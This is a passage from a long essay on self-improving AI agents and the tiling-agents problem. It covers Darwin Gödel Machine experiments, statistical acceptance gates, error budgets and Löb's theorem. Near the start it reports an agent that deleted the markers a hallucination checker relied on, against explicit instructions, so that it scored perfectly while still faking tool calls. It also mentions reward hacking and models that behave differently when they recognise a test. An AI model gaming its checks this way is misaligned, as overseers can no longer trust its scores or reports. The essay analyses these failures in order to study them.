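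Zhang and colleagues tried to remove this fault by selecting for agents without it. The software inserted special markers whenever an agent really used a tool. A checking function then searched the model's plain text for these markers, which could appear there only if the model was imitating a tool call. Agents could score up to 2.0 for using tools without imitating tool calls. One agent reached 1.67 by legitimate means, such as stripping imitated tool calls from the output. Another reached 2.0 after two modifications by removing the code that inserted the markers, against explicit instructions. The checking function then found no markers, although the model still invented tool calls.

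The scoring rule ranked the cheat above the repair. People noticed because they read the code changes, which the archive records in full. They had also hidden the checking functions from the agents, because they had found that agents cheated this way more often when they could see those functions. The case covers only three tasks and one measure, but *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for MIRI, finds that models increasingly cheat on tests and that more capable models do so in more sophisticated ways.

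A proof-based agent would fail differently. If its goal sentence described the markers instead of honest tool use, the agent could prove that deleting the markers achieves the goal. Proof protects against false beliefs about whether a change meets the stated standard, but here the standard was flawed.

### High scorers with poor descendants

The DGM's choice of parents relies on Zhang and colleagues' stated assumption that an agent that is better at programming tasks is also better at improving itself, since self-improvement is a programming task. Wang, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, tested this assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2025).

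They define an agent's value for self-improvement by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor together with all its descendants. The clade-metaproductivity, or CMP, of an agent is the score one can expect from the best member of its clade once the search is over. Nobody knows this number in advance, so they estimate it by pooling test results across the clade as it stands:

estimated CMP = tests passed in the clade / tests taken in the clade

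For example, suppose agent P has passed 20 of 40 tests, and its two children have passed 10 of 40 each. Agent Q has passed 16 of 40, and its two children have passed 24 and 26 of 40. P's own score is higher, at 50% to Q's 40%. But when each agent's results are pooled with its children's, P has 40 passes in 120 tests, or 33%, and Q has 66 in 120, or 55%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) picks parents at random, with odds that favour high pooled estimates, so it would usually develop Q's line further.

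Wang and colleagues compared their pooled estimate with the criteria used by the DGM and by SICA, the Self-Improving Coding Agent, another 2025 system. In SICA's loop, as summarized in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the agent with the best benchmark results becomes the editor that writes the next version. For each finished search, Wang and colleagues measured how well each criterion had predicted the best score among an agent's descendants, using a correlation where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means none. On a 60-task sample of SWE-bench Verified, the correlation was 0.285 for the DGM's criterion, 0.444 for SICA's and 0.778 for the pooled estimate. On Polyglot, the correlations were 0.383, 0.274 and 0.626. The researchers left the branch with the best descendant out of their own estimate, because its results would have included the score being predicted.

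These correlations give more weight to agents with more test results. Without the weighting, the HGM's advantage on SWE-bench is much smaller (0.512, against 0.444 for SICA and 0.406 for the DGM), though its advantage on Polyglot grows. The gain in final scores was also modest. Starting from an agent that solved 40% of the 60 tasks, the HGM reached 56.7% (34 tasks), the DGM 53.3% (32) and SICA 50.0% (30). The HGM used less than half of the DGM's computing time. The weak correlation between an agent's current performance and that of its descendants is the finding that matters for tiling agents, because it appeared in both older systems and on both benchmarks.

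Wang and colleagues also prove a theorem that links their work to the original Gödel machine. Anyone who knew the true CMP of every agent could make the same choices as a Gödel machine without proving anything. The theorem assumes that only the final agent's score counts, that tests can be repeated without affecting one another, that proofs use no resources, and that each self-modification uses one unit of a fixed budget. Schmidhuber's machine had a single life in which every action might change what came next, and searching for proofs used up part of that life.

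The true CMP resembles what A1 needed to establish about A0, namely how things will go if A1 builds A0 and A0 then acts as it sees fit. The HGM can only estimate CMP from past results. A newly built agent has no descendants, so its clade contains only itself and the pooled score is its own score. When a parent would have to decide whether to approve a child, the HGM therefore has only the child's own score, which proved to be weak evidence in the HGM experiments. The HGM instead builds the child first and judges its lineage later, which works as long as no child can do lasting damage.

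### Systems that edit their own editor

The DGM's agents could not change the human-written instructions that o1 followed when diagnosing each parent's failures. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed that restriction. A hyperagent is a single program with one part that solves tasks and another that modifies programs, including itself. The modifying part receives the code, the results of earlier agents and the number of rounds left, and it may change any of that code.

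Hyperagents improved on programming tasks about as much as the DGM had. They also improved at reviewing scientific papers and designing rewards for robots, where the DGM did poorly without special adaptation. Some of the changes were to the improvement process itself, such as adding a memory that lasted from one round to the next and a record of which changes had helped. The part of the system that makes changes was still useful when it was moved from paper review and robotics to a new task, grading mathematics.

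However, the language models were frozen, people set the tasks and the evaluation, and in the main experiments people also wrote the rule for choosing parents. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues report only preliminary attempts to let the system change that rule, and they do not claim to have shown improvement that accelerates or continues without limit. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (August 2026), whose subtitle describes recursive self-improvement "via comparative evolution", adds another coding system to the family.

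Some other designs have no archive. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which writes and revises its own tools while working on a software problem, and Gödel Agent, which alters its own code while that code is running. These agents adopt changes themselves instead of submitting them to a selection procedure, and the underlying language model stays the same. When Live-SWE-Agent writes a search tool, it has to judge whether the tool works, but it does not have to judge a new reasoner, because the model that wrote the tool is the one that will use it.

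### How laboratories build the next model

Companies train the largest models through a long series of small changes to a network's parameters, rather than by evolving them in an archive. An algorithm makes each change to improve the score on a measure that people have chosen. People also decide which data to use, which experiments to run and whether to release the result. Models now do more of the work surrounding training.

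Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published the most detailed figures. According to *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its programming tool Claude Code. In January 2026, a company spokesperson put the share at 70% to 90% and said that Claude Code had written about 90% of its own code (Fortune, 2026). In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

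Anthropic reported all these figures about a model it sells, and it used its own models to make the ratings behind the 26%. The share of code is also a poor measure of who is in charge. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* notes that Anthropic concedes that counting lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and describes engineers who now direct and review code instead of typing it. An engineer who asks for a faster data pipeline and approves the result has still decided what the pipeline is for. The figure for research that Claude leads is a better measure, since leading includes some choice of what to do next, but it depends on how the raters distinguish leading from helping.

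### Three things that "self-improving" can mean

News reports and research papers use "self-improving" for at least three different processes, and the tiling model bears on each of them differently.

**A fixed model rewrites the software around it.** The DGM, the HGM and the hyperagents all work this way. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) divides such changes into changes to an agent's assets, such as its memory, skills and tools, and changes to its architecture, such as its workflow. It puts changes to the model in a separate category. Because the model is frozen, parent and child have the same parameters, and the child inherits any goals or habits that training left in them. The new code can still change the agent's behaviour a great deal, as removing the markers did.

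These systems do some reasoning about their successors. The DGM prompts o1 for a change that will make the next agent a better programmer. A hyperagent is closer to A1's situation, because it modifies the program that will make the next modifications and may aim at benefits many generations later. But it doesn't have to conclude that its child's judgement is reliable before the child can run, because test results determine whether the child enters the archive. The agents also aren't asked whether a child will keep the goal. The benchmark serves as the goal, and it is outside the code they are supposed to edit.

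**A model helps people train the next one.** Here the parameters do change, so the new model may differ from the old one in its goals as well as its abilities, and people have to decide whether to trust it. They can review code that Claude has written, much as A1 can check a finished proof from A0, but they cannot review billions of fitted parameters that way. They also cannot predict everything a more capable model will do, so the Vingean principle applies to them. They rely on tests, monitoring and general knowledge of how training works. They don't require a proof, so Löb's theorem does not stop them.

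The current model contributes code, experiments and sometimes the direction of a project, but none of this requires it to decide whether its successor is fit to run. If a laboratory let the current model choose the training objective and approve the result, the model would be in A1's position, except that it would rely on evidence instead of proof. Figures such as Anthropic's 26% do not show how close laboratories are to that point, because a model can lead a project on faster training while people make every decision about release.

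Most present systems do not keep learning after release. Sakana AI describes them as learning only during training, after which their intelligence is "locked in place". A system that kept adjusting its parameters as it worked would become its own successor many times a day. Its goals could drift along with its skills, which makes continual learning a safety problem in its own right.

Yet this process leaves the least room for A1's reasoning. In the simplest version, a learning rule changes the parameters after each batch of experience, and the agent neither proposes nor approves the change. No theory has to prove another sound, because nothing evaluates the new parameters before they take effect. A designer could have the system evaluate every update and reject the bad ones. The system would then use its current parameters to evaluate their replacements, and any flaw in that evaluation would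 also affect which replacements it accepted.

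## Can testing replace proof as a reason to trust a successor?

The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps a modified agent if it still works, and laboratories release new models largely on the basis of tests. Neither practice requires anyone to prove a theory sound. But in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013), Yudkowsky also argued against relying on tests, and this argument does not use Löb's theorem. It applies to self-modifications that could fail catastrophically, such as changes to the code that represents or interprets the agent's goals. He was concerned with how risks combine over a long series of changes, and he denied that he was after a feeling of absolute safety.

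### Risks that add up and risks that are shared

The per-step failure probability is the chance that one self-modification goes badly wrong, given that all earlier ones went well. If it equals p at every step, the chance that n steps all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 0.1%, that chance is about 99% for ten steps, 90% for a hundred and 37% for a thousand. An agent that looks very safe at each change will therefore probably fail at some point within a thousand changes.

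Now suppose the agent proves each change safe, always from the same axioms, and that there is a 5% chance that the axioms are false. If they are true, everything the agent proves from them is also true, so the chance that every change is safe is at least 95%, whether there are a thousand changes or a million. This is what Yudkowsky meant when he wrote that proofs are as strong as their axioms. The agent takes the risk of false axioms once for the whole series, while testing leaves some new risk with each change.

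Proofs also add some new risk at each step, so the contrast is less clean than it is in these numbers. A stray particle can flip a bit while the proof checker runs, although redundant hardware makes this very unlikely. More seriously, an agent that moves to a new kind of chip needs a new premise about how that chip behaves, and engineers establish such premises by measurement. A risk that all the steps share isn't necessarily small either, and a flaw in the goal sentence affects every step, just as a false axiom does.

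With testing, too, steps can share risks. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a laboratory's testing method cannot detect some dangerous flaw, and that otherwise the method catches every dangerous change. The chance that a thousand steps all succeed is again at least 95%. A long run of successes is then evidence that the method works, so the per-step failure probability falls as the run continues. The 37% figure applies only if each step brings a danger that earlier successes did nothing to rule out.

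Whether experience with earlier self-modifications carries over to later ones is an empirical question. It probably does for small edits to a fixed set of tools, because they resemble one another enough. An increase in capability is more worrying because it can make possible behaviour that no earlier version could have shown, and the record of those versions then provides little evidence about that behaviour.

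### How many clean tests a step needs

Suppose a tester runs a successor through n independent tests and accepts it only if it never fails. A successor with failure rate p passes them all with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, the tester needs 0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or about 3,000 tests without a failure. This is called the rule of three, because the number of tests is roughly 3/p. If the tester allows one failure, the number rises to about 4,700.

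One test here has to cover everything the successor will do before its own replacement takes over. If a test covers only one task and the successor will perform ten thousand, a 0.1% failure rate per task makes at least one failure almost certain.

Three thousand tests per step are too few for a long series. They establish only that the failure rate is at most 0.1%, and at that rate the series has a 37% chance of lasting a thousand steps. Each judgement also has a 5% chance of error, so if a thousand candidates in a row had failure rates just above the limit, the tester would wrongly accept about fifty.

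For a series with no last step, both the permitted failure rate and the permitted error must shrink quickly enough for their sums to stay finite. The fractions 6/(π²k²), for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, add up to exactly 1. Let the permitted failure rate and the permitted error at step k both equal

εₖ = 0.05 × 6/(π²k²) ≈ 0.0304/k²

Each then sums to 5% over the infinite series. The number of clean tests at step k is ln(εₖ)/ln(1 − εₖ), or roughly ln(1/εₖ)/εₖ.

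| Step | Permitted failure rate, and permitted error | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.04% | 114 |
| 10 | 0.0304% | about 26,600 |
| 100 | 0.000304% | about 4.2 million |
| 1,000 | 0.00000304% | about 570 million |

In return, the tester has at most a 5% chance of ever accepting a successor that exceeds its permitted failure rate. Successors within their permitted rates together have at most a 5% chance of ever failing. The chance that either happens is therefore at most 10%, however long the series continues.

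Nearly all the tests are needed because the permitted failure rate keeps shrinking. If that rate stayed at 0.1% and only the permitted error shrank, step 1,000 would need about 17,300 clean tests instead of 570 million. A tester needs relatively few extra tests to become very sure of a statement, but showing that a failure is as rare as one in 33 million takes more than 33 million tests.

The series also needs more tests because it has no planned end. A designer who knew there would be exactly a thousand steps could split both allowances evenly among them. Each step would then need about 198,000 clean tests, or 198 million in all. The schedule in the table needs about 183 billion for the same thousand steps.

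If a test takes one minute, 570 million tests would occupy one machine for about 1,080 years, or ten thousand machines for about 40 days. A well-funded laboratory could do that for one important change, but not for every change. The number of tests required also roughly quadruples each time the step number doubles.

### When a mistake can be undone

In this calculation, every failure is permanent. Suppose instead that a monitor catches 99% of failures and restores the previous version before any lasting harm. If the probability of failure is 0.1% per step, lasting damage then occurs in one step in 100,000 on average, and the chance of completing a thousand steps without any is about 99%.

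A monitor helps only if it still works after the failure. If a change alters how the agent interprets its goal, the new version may see no reason to go back, so something outside its control must be able to restore the old version. Yudkowsky's argument was about changes of this kind. It is much weaker for a change like adding a bad search tool that lowers one benchmark score.

Independence between tests also matters within a single step. Running a successor thirty times on each of a hundred tasks produces 3,000 results, but they may give no information about any other task. Repeating a test reduces the effect of chance on its result but doesn't add new tasks to the test set.

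### The 2013 exchange about statistical guarantees

In October 2013, Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, discussed its strategy with Holden Karnofsky, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei. Karnofsky had co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell. Steinhardt and Amodei were researchers with machine learning experience, and Amodei later co-founded Anthropic. MIRI (2014) published the transcript.

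Amodei asked about learned perception. Nobody can say exactly what a learned vision system does when it classifies an image, but he doubted that this would make an AI that used one dangerous, since the AI could come to understand the module and its limitations. Yudkowsky largely agreed about vision. He would accept a well-understood learning algorithm in a safe design, as long as it supplied beliefs and did not choose actions. He wanted rigour in the parts that control self-modification, where one error could distort the system's purpose from then on. He feared that those parts would use a process that mutates policies, runs them in simulation and keeps whichever worked best in the last thousand trials.

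Steinhardt objected that a system which blindly kept whatever had worked before would function too poorly to be a threat. He pointed to the brain, where no small central part makes decisions alone, so one bad suggestion does not ruin everything. He also saw a wide range of options between trusting a component's output without evidence and demanding a proof from it.

Yudkowsky replied that the basic difficulty is a change of context, since ten thousand trials in simulation followed by one in the real world are not ten thousand and one draws from the same distribution. When Steinhardt suggested that Yudkowsky distrusted every statistical guarantee, Yudkowsky answered, "I trust statistical guarantees to do what the guarantee actually says." If a thousand independent and identically distributed draws from a barrel produced no failures, he would trust that the next draw had less than a one in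 a thousand chance of failing.

The barrel figure matches Laplace's rule of succession, which initially treats every failure rate as equally likely and gives 1 in 1,002 after a thousand clean draws. But a tester who wants 95% confidence can claim only that the rate is below about 0.3%. Yudkowsky's main point still holds. Suppose a situation makes up one in 100,000 test cases but one in ten cases after release, and the successor always fails in it. A tester who runs 3,000 tests has about a 97% chance of never meeting the situation. The clean record then correctly supports a failure rate below 0.1% on the test distribution, but the successor fails in a tenth of its real work.

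Running more tests of the same kind is an inefficient way to find failures that arise only in certain situations, and it cannot find them if those situations never occur in testing. Superintelligence is the extreme case, since Yudkowsky expected it to change many conditions that nobody could have varied beforehand. A successor that can recognise a test creates the same difficulty without being superintelligent, because it can behave differently in tests and in use.

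Yudkowsky conceded that a system built to tolerate many kinds of disturbance usually tolerates some others too, which he called accidental generalization. This gives Steinhardt's position some support. Their disagreement was about how far such robustness extends, and neither had a measurement of it. Yudkowsky also said he would gladly accept a real 99.999% guarantee, but he doubted that statistical testing could deliver even 90% for a superintelligence. He thought anyone who had reached 90% could probably get much higher with a little more effort. That is true when the remaining doubt comes from having too few samples. But when the doubt is about whether the results carry over to a different context, more samples don't reduce it, and a tester can stay at 90% indefinitely. The 90% is then a judgement about how similar the two contexts are, rather than a figure calculated from samples.

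### Gates that test every change

Since 2025, researchers have built gates that account for the accumulation of errors. A gate is a procedure that compares a candidate with the current version and determines whether to adopt it. The simplest gate adopts any candidate with a higher test score, including many that scored higher only by luck. An ordinary significance test is stricter, but it is valid only if the tester fixes the number of observations in advance. A tester who checks the result after every task and stops when it looks good is more likely to get a false success by chance.

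A gate can avoid this fault by treating the comparison as a series of bets. A gambler starts with one dollar and bets on each task that the candidate will beat the current version, staking a fraction λ of her money. If X is the candidate's score minus the current version's, a number between −1 and 1, each task multiplies her money by 1 + λX. If the candidate is no better on average, the expected value of her money never rises above one dollar. Ville's inequality then implies that her chance of ever reaching 1/α dollars is at most α.

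For a permitted error of 5%, she has to reach 20 dollars. If she stakes a fifth of her money each time and every task is a clear win, this takes 17 wins. The 5% limit covers all of the betting, so the gate may check her total after every task and stop as soon as she reaches 20 dollars. Statisticians call a test with this property anytime-valid.

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, use such tests in place of the original Gödel machine's proofs. They give attempt k a permitted error αₖ, chosen so that all the αₖ together add up to no more than a budget δ. The chance that the gate ever adopts a change that is not an improvement is then at most

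α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … ≤ δ

One of their schedules is 6δ/(π²k²), the same series as in the table above. The guarantee holds even if later candidates depend on earlier results, provided that the tester fixes each candidate before drawing the data used to test it. Failed attempts use up part of the budget too. If the measure of improvement stays the same throughout, then with probability at least 1 − δ the system never gets worse by that measure.

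This kind of evidence is far cheaper than 570 million clean tests. Wu and colleagues give a sufficient sample size for a simple version of the test, with scores from 0 to 1, a true average gain of μ and a chance β of missing it:

n > (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/αₖ) + √ln(1/β))²

With the same 5% budget as before, an average gain of 0.1 and a 5% chance of missing it, the formula gives about 2,600 paired comparisons at the first attempt and about 6,900 at the thousandth. The number of comparisons grows this slowly because the gate has to establish a difference in averages, and that difference doesn't have to shrink from step to step.

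For the same reason, the guarantee does not answer Yudkowsky's argument. A change that raises the average score by ten points but destroys the system once in 100,000 runs is an improvement by this standard, so the gate should accept it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not limit catastrophic losses. A designer could define the score so that one catastrophe outweighs any ordinary gain, but the tester would then have to measure the rate of catastrophes, which would again require enormous samples.

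The experiments show a modest benefit from the statistical gate. In one, a program repeatedly adjusted a method for computing integrals to solve as many of 36 problems as possible within a set error. When it adopted every change that looked good on eight quick comparisons, 76.5% of 2,000 simulated histories contained at least one bad change, compared with none under the statistical gate. But the gate raised the final success rate only from 75.8% to 77.7%, and it used almost nine times as many comparisons. A gate that allowed a 5% chance of error on each change, with no overall budget, also made no mistakes and needed fewer comparisons. At a stricter error tolerance, the quick comparisons alone made no mistakes and reached the same final result as the statistical gate.

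Another experiment used a real learned system, an image classifier. The first candidate beat its parent by 11.9 percentage points on 25,000 paired draws, and the gate adopted it. Wu and colleagues then trained further candidates from the new version. The best of these gained 0.4 points on development data, but on fresh draws it corrected 401 of its parent's errors and made 405 new ones, so the gate kept the parent. Two decisions are too few to measure an error rate over a long series, but in the second, the gate rejected a candidate that a simple comparison of development scores would have accepted.

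### A budget that runs low

A strict overall error budget makes later improvements harder to accept. In one of Wu and colleagues' simulations, an improvement of 0.1 had a 28.7% chance of passing the main test at a fixed 5% error level. Under the shared budget, the chance fell to 4.6% at the tenth attempt and about 1% at the fortieth. Part of this drop came from the particular bets they used, but even the best possible test with the same number of observations would have passed the improvement only 14.6% of the time at the tenth attempt.

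The approach also has a proven limit. Suppose the data from any one attempt can favour a candidate only up to a fixed strength, as when each attempt yields at most 512 win-or-lose results. If the test also meets a few further conditions, then with probability one the gate will adopt only finitely many changes, however long it runs. That number may be astronomically large, so the theorem can't be used to predict when a real system would stop adopting changes.

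The result resembles the chain of ever weaker theories in the tiling model, where each approval also uses up something that later generations need. But the statistical limit is easier to escape, because a tester who can collect more data at later attempts may avoid it. An agent that runs out of layers of axioms cannot escape this way, because further evidence for PA does not help it prove that PA is sound.

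### A gate around a frozen model

Biswa Sengupta's *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) builds on the Statistical Gödel Machine for language-model agents. Its system, SEA, may change a small component that chooses among short strategy instructions, and it may edit the surrounding software, including prompts, tools and step limits. It does not change the underlying model. The gates and the error budget are outside the agent.

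The gate for edits to this software works as follows. The frozen model proposes an edit, such as a different step limit. SEA runs the old and new versions on the same tasks with matched random seeds, and calculates a lower limit for the average gain that remains valid at every look. It then subtracts an allowance for the way the edit itself may change the situations the agent meets. SEA adopts the edit only if the result is no lower than a small permitted loss, and otherwise keeps the old version. The permitted error at the k-th confirmation is

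δₖ = δ₀/(Z k log²(k + 1)), with Z ≈ 3.39

which adds up to the total budget δ₀ without anyone having to say in advance how many edits there will be.

The gate is therefore meant to certify only that an edit does not lower an average reward by more than a set amount, with a limited chance of ever being wrong. Even this has not been proved for SEA. The statistical tools all have proofs, but only for settings where the learner does not influence its own data, and Sengupta describes their combination as "an empirical construct we do not prove safe". The allowance for changed situations depends on how sensitive those situations are to an edit. SEA assumes a value for this sensitivity because it has no valid way to estimate it while running. The allowance is at least an attempt to deal with Yudkowsky's change of context, which most gates ignore.

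The reported results provide little evidence about the gate. Sengupta ran the system on 52 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which the Darwin Gödel Machine also used. With GPT-5.5 as the frozen model, a control version with every algorithm switched off solved 29 tasks, and the full system solved 34. But the full system ran without the gate for software edits, because one round took about 90 minutes, compared with about 7 for the other scheduled components together. When Sengupta ran this gate alone, the system adopted no edits.

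That run still solved 36 tasks, the highest score in the comparison. Since the gate had adopted nothing, the agent was working in the same configuration as the control, and Sengupta rightly treats the 36 as luck. But this casts doubt on the main result, because two runs of the same configuration differed by seven tasks, more than the five-task gain credited to the full system. The system showed gains on all five models tested, which is some evidence of a real effect, but each figure comes from a single run.

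SEA also contains a better example of what testing can do. About half of the edits proposed by a group of models were failing to apply, and the cause appeared to be formatting marks that the models had copied from a list of changes. SEA tested the obvious repair, stripping the marks, on 34 recorded failures. It fixed none of them, because the edits were aimed at code that an earlier change had already replaced. Without the test, a programmer confident in the diagnosis would have installed the repair. A proof that the repair removed the marks would have been correct, but it would not have shown that the edits would then apply.

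### What strictness costs

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) compares several gates on the same task of improving an agent's software around a frozen language model. Each gate ran for 30 rounds with five random seeds on two reading benchmarks and one programming benchmark, each with two models. The greedy gate accepts any higher score. PACE limits the chance of error on each change separately. Two versions of the Statistical Gödel Machine limit the chance of any error in the whole run. The paper's own gate, TRUST, limits the expected share of bad changes among those it accepts. The table gives averages over the six combinations of benchmark and model.

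| Gate | Accepted changes that did not improve the agent | Final gain, in points | Largest drop from an earlier level, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 45.6% | 23.6 | 4.96 |
| PACE | 1.1% | 22.4 | 0.01 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine (Hoeffding test) | 0% | 2.8 | 0 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine (Bernstein test) | None accepted | 0 | 0 |
| TRUST | 2.8% | 24.8 | 0.05 |

Nearly half of the changes the greedy gate accepted were not improvements, yet its final gain was only about one point below TRUST's. A bad change lowered accuracy by a few points, and a later good change could make up the loss. When mistakes are this small and recoverable, a crude test is almost good enough. The gates with the kind of guarantee that an irreversible process would need accepted a total of three changes across all the runs, so they were safe mainly because they accepted so few. With only 200 validation examples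 for each benchmark, they rarely had enough evidence to accept a change.

TRUST achieves its better balance by guaranteeing less. In these experiments, its settings guaranteed that, on average, no more than 30% of accepted changes would make the agent worse by ten points or more. The actual share was far lower. But a series of changes that each lost nine points would not violate the guarantee. Wu and colleagues describe the same danger in medical software, where regulators may approve a version that is not much worse than the last, and many such approvals add up to a serious decline. Limiting the share of bad changes also helps little if a single one can be fatal, because the number permitted grows with the number of changes accepted.

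Gao and colleagues also had to deal with test sets becoming less reliable with repeated use. When a system sees which candidates passed, it can propose later candidates that suit those particular examples. TRUST requires stronger evidence when it reuses examples, but people choose the size of this correction, and the guarantee holds only if it is large enough. In one of their experiments, the share of accepted changes that were not improvements was 23.3% with no correction and zero with the strongest correction they tried.

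No gate can correct a test that measures the wrong thing. If a programming benchmark rejects some correct solutions, a gate will favour agents that write the solutions the benchmark accepts, and more data will only strengthen this bias. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, one agent removed the markers used to check for honest tool use. It would have easily passed an anytime-valid test, because its score really was higher.

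### Proving some parts and testing others

Muehlhauser suggested in the 2013 conversation that a safe AI would need the mixture of methods that engineers use for a Mars rover. They test some parts statistically, prove certain properties of others, and add spare hardware in case a cosmic ray damages a component. Steinhardt thought the comparison made formal methods look better than they are, because space is an unusually simple environment. Muehlhauser agreed that even a Mars rover does not rely entirely on proof.

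Engineers in fields such as nuclear power and aviation often combine proofs, tests and other evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. A safety case for a new AI agent might include a proof that its sandbox blocks access to the network, tests of its behaviour inside the sandbox, and evidence that operators can shut it down. It has to state the conditions under which the argument holds, so reviewers can check whether those conditions have changed.

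A safety case can also change how risk accumulates. If every successor needs a completely new argument, each one adds a new chance of error, and the risk accumulates as before. But successive arguments share much of their risk if they rely on the same proven sandbox and the same well-tested account of how training shapes behaviour. This benefit lasts only while the sandbox and the account still hold for later systems, and a sandbox that contains one agent may not contain a much more capable one.

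An agent can also make proof easier by building only successors that it knows how to check. For instance, it might divide the possible states of the world into a finite number of regions and work out which ones a proposed program could reach. This analysis would sometimes include transitions that cannot really happen, but if it still finds no dangerous region reachable, the program is safe within that description of the world. A computer can carry out this check without proving anything about the soundness of its own theory. The method suits a single successor of a known design, but it is much harder to apply to the millionth descendant, whose design nobody has seen. The Vingean principle applies in that case, and trusting the descendant requires a general reason to trust its builders' judgement, whether from proof or from experience.

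All the statistical gates avoid this question by keeping the evaluator fixed. In Wu and colleagues' framework, a candidate may change a model, a training procedure or the code for a task, but not the evaluator, the confirmation data or the record of the error budget. Weaver similarly suggests that a self-modifying agent should leave part of its code alone. A fixed evaluator works as long as it can still tell good successors from bad ones. But a sufficiently capable successor will solve every task in the old test set or learn to recognise the set, and somebody will then have to replace it. Wu and colleagues state that a change to the evaluator needs a separate argument for its validity, and that certificates issued under the old rule do not authorize the change.

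## Does the obstacle depend on a fixed set of axioms and unlimited computation?

The tiling model fixes its agents' axioms, much as the statistical gates fix their evaluator. Critics object that a learner has no fixed axioms. It revises its beliefs as evidence comes in, so it could learn to trust its own reasoning as people learn to trust arithmetic, by using it for years without trouble. Critics also point out that real machines have limited time and memory, whereas Löb's theorem allows proofs of any length.

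### Learning that arithmetic can be trusted

Suppose an agent starts with PA and, over several years, checks thousands of PA's theorems by direct calculation and finds none false. It concludes that PA is sound and adopts this as a premise. Löb's theorem does not forbid this, because the agent inferred PA's soundness from experience rather than proving it within PA. The agent can now approve a successor that acts on proofs in PA, because it can now infer that a statement is true from the fact that the successor proved it.

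However, the agent now reasons in a stronger theory, PA+1, which is PA with the soundness schema for PA added. A copy of the agent would also use PA+1, which does not prove its own soundness. The agent can therefore trust machines that reason in PA but not those that reason in PA+1. It has good grounds for accepting that PA+1 is sound too, because the axioms PA+1 adds are true if PA is sound. But accepting this moves the agent to PA+2, which does not prove its own soundness either.

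An agent can't avoid the obstacle by accepting each further level of axioms as the question arises. If a mechanical rule generates the new axioms, the policy amounts to one larger fixed theory with the same difficulty. If the new axioms depend on what the agent observes, nobody can list them in advance, but the difficulty remains, because when the agent decides whether to build a copy, it has a definite set of premises and the copy would start with the same set. Learning avoids the obstacle only if the agent may act on its evidence that a theory is sound without first making that conclusion a premise for further proofs, in which case it is no longer a proof-based agent.

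### Beliefs that the learner can take back

The agent in this example only adds beliefs. A real learner also gives some up, and this makes more of a difference.

Suppose a learner has a numbered list of candidate axioms. It never stops searching for contradictions, and it relies only on the longest opening stretch of the list in which it has found none. If it finds a contradiction among the first thousand axioms, it drops the thousandth, and earlier ones too if necessary. A belief is settled if it follows from axioms that the learner will never drop. The learner can give a short proof that its settled beliefs are consistent, since a contradiction among them would have made it drop one of the axioms involved. The logician Solomon Feferman published the construction behind this example in 1960, with PA's axioms as the list.

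Feferman's result is compatible with Gödel's theorem, which assumes that a finished proof is enough to establish permanently that the theory proves a sentence. A settled belief also requires the learner to keep the axioms forever, and no finite check can establish that it will. Axiom 4, the condition that if the theory proves a sentence, it also proves that the sentence is provable, fails for settled beliefs.

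This strengthens the critic's case. In the register task, simple arithmetic refutes every wrong pair of numbers, so a learner of this kind could prove that no copy of it will ever have a settled belief that 3 and 5 meet the goal. But the copy has to write to the registers at a particular moment, based on what it believes then, and it may later give that belief up. The proof covers only beliefs that the copy would keep however long it reconsidered them. That may be enough for actions the learner can undo, but not for irreversible ones.

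Full self-trust, meaning □S → S for every sentence S, is still unattainable even for settled beliefs, as an argument shorter than Löb's shows. Here □S means "I conclude S", and d is a sentence equivalent to "I do not conclude d".

1. □d → d. This is the instance of self-trust for d.
2. □d → ¬□d. The sentence d means ¬□d, so line 1 turns into this.
3. ¬□d. Line 2 shows that □d would contradict itself.
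4. d. Line 3 is what d means.
5. □d. The reasoner has just concluded d, and by necessitation it registers that it has done so.

Lines 3 and 5 contradict each other. The argument is a variant of a paradox about knowledge that the philosophers David Kaplan and Richard Montague published in 1960. It uses neither distribution nor Axiom 4, so a reasoner that fails those conditions still cannot fully trust itself. Failing them can only let it trust itself partially, for example by proving that its settled beliefs are consistent.

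### Do a language model's beliefs meet the conditions?

Löb's theorem applies to beliefs as well as proofs, provided that the believer can form self-referential sentences and satisfies the three conditions. It also requires a definite set of beliefs, so that "the agent believes S" is either true or false. A language model probably meets only the self-reference requirement.

Distribution requires beliefs to be closed under inference, so a model that believes A and "if A then B" must also believe B. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) tests how far models meet their own standards of inference. The researchers collected flawed proofs written by each of nine leading models, took from each proof one step that did not follow from its premises, and asked the same model whether it followed. The models recognised that it did not. GPT-5.2 rejected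 one of its own steps and gave the obvious counterexample. The researchers call this inconsistent judgement epistemic instability.

The same experiment casts doubt on whether the models have a definite set of beliefs. A model treats an inference as valid when writing a proof but rejects it when asked about it separately. This could mean that the model believes the inference is invalid and made a slip in the proof, or that it has no single opinion. Löb's proof can't be applied to the model until someone decides which of the model's outputs count as its beliefs.

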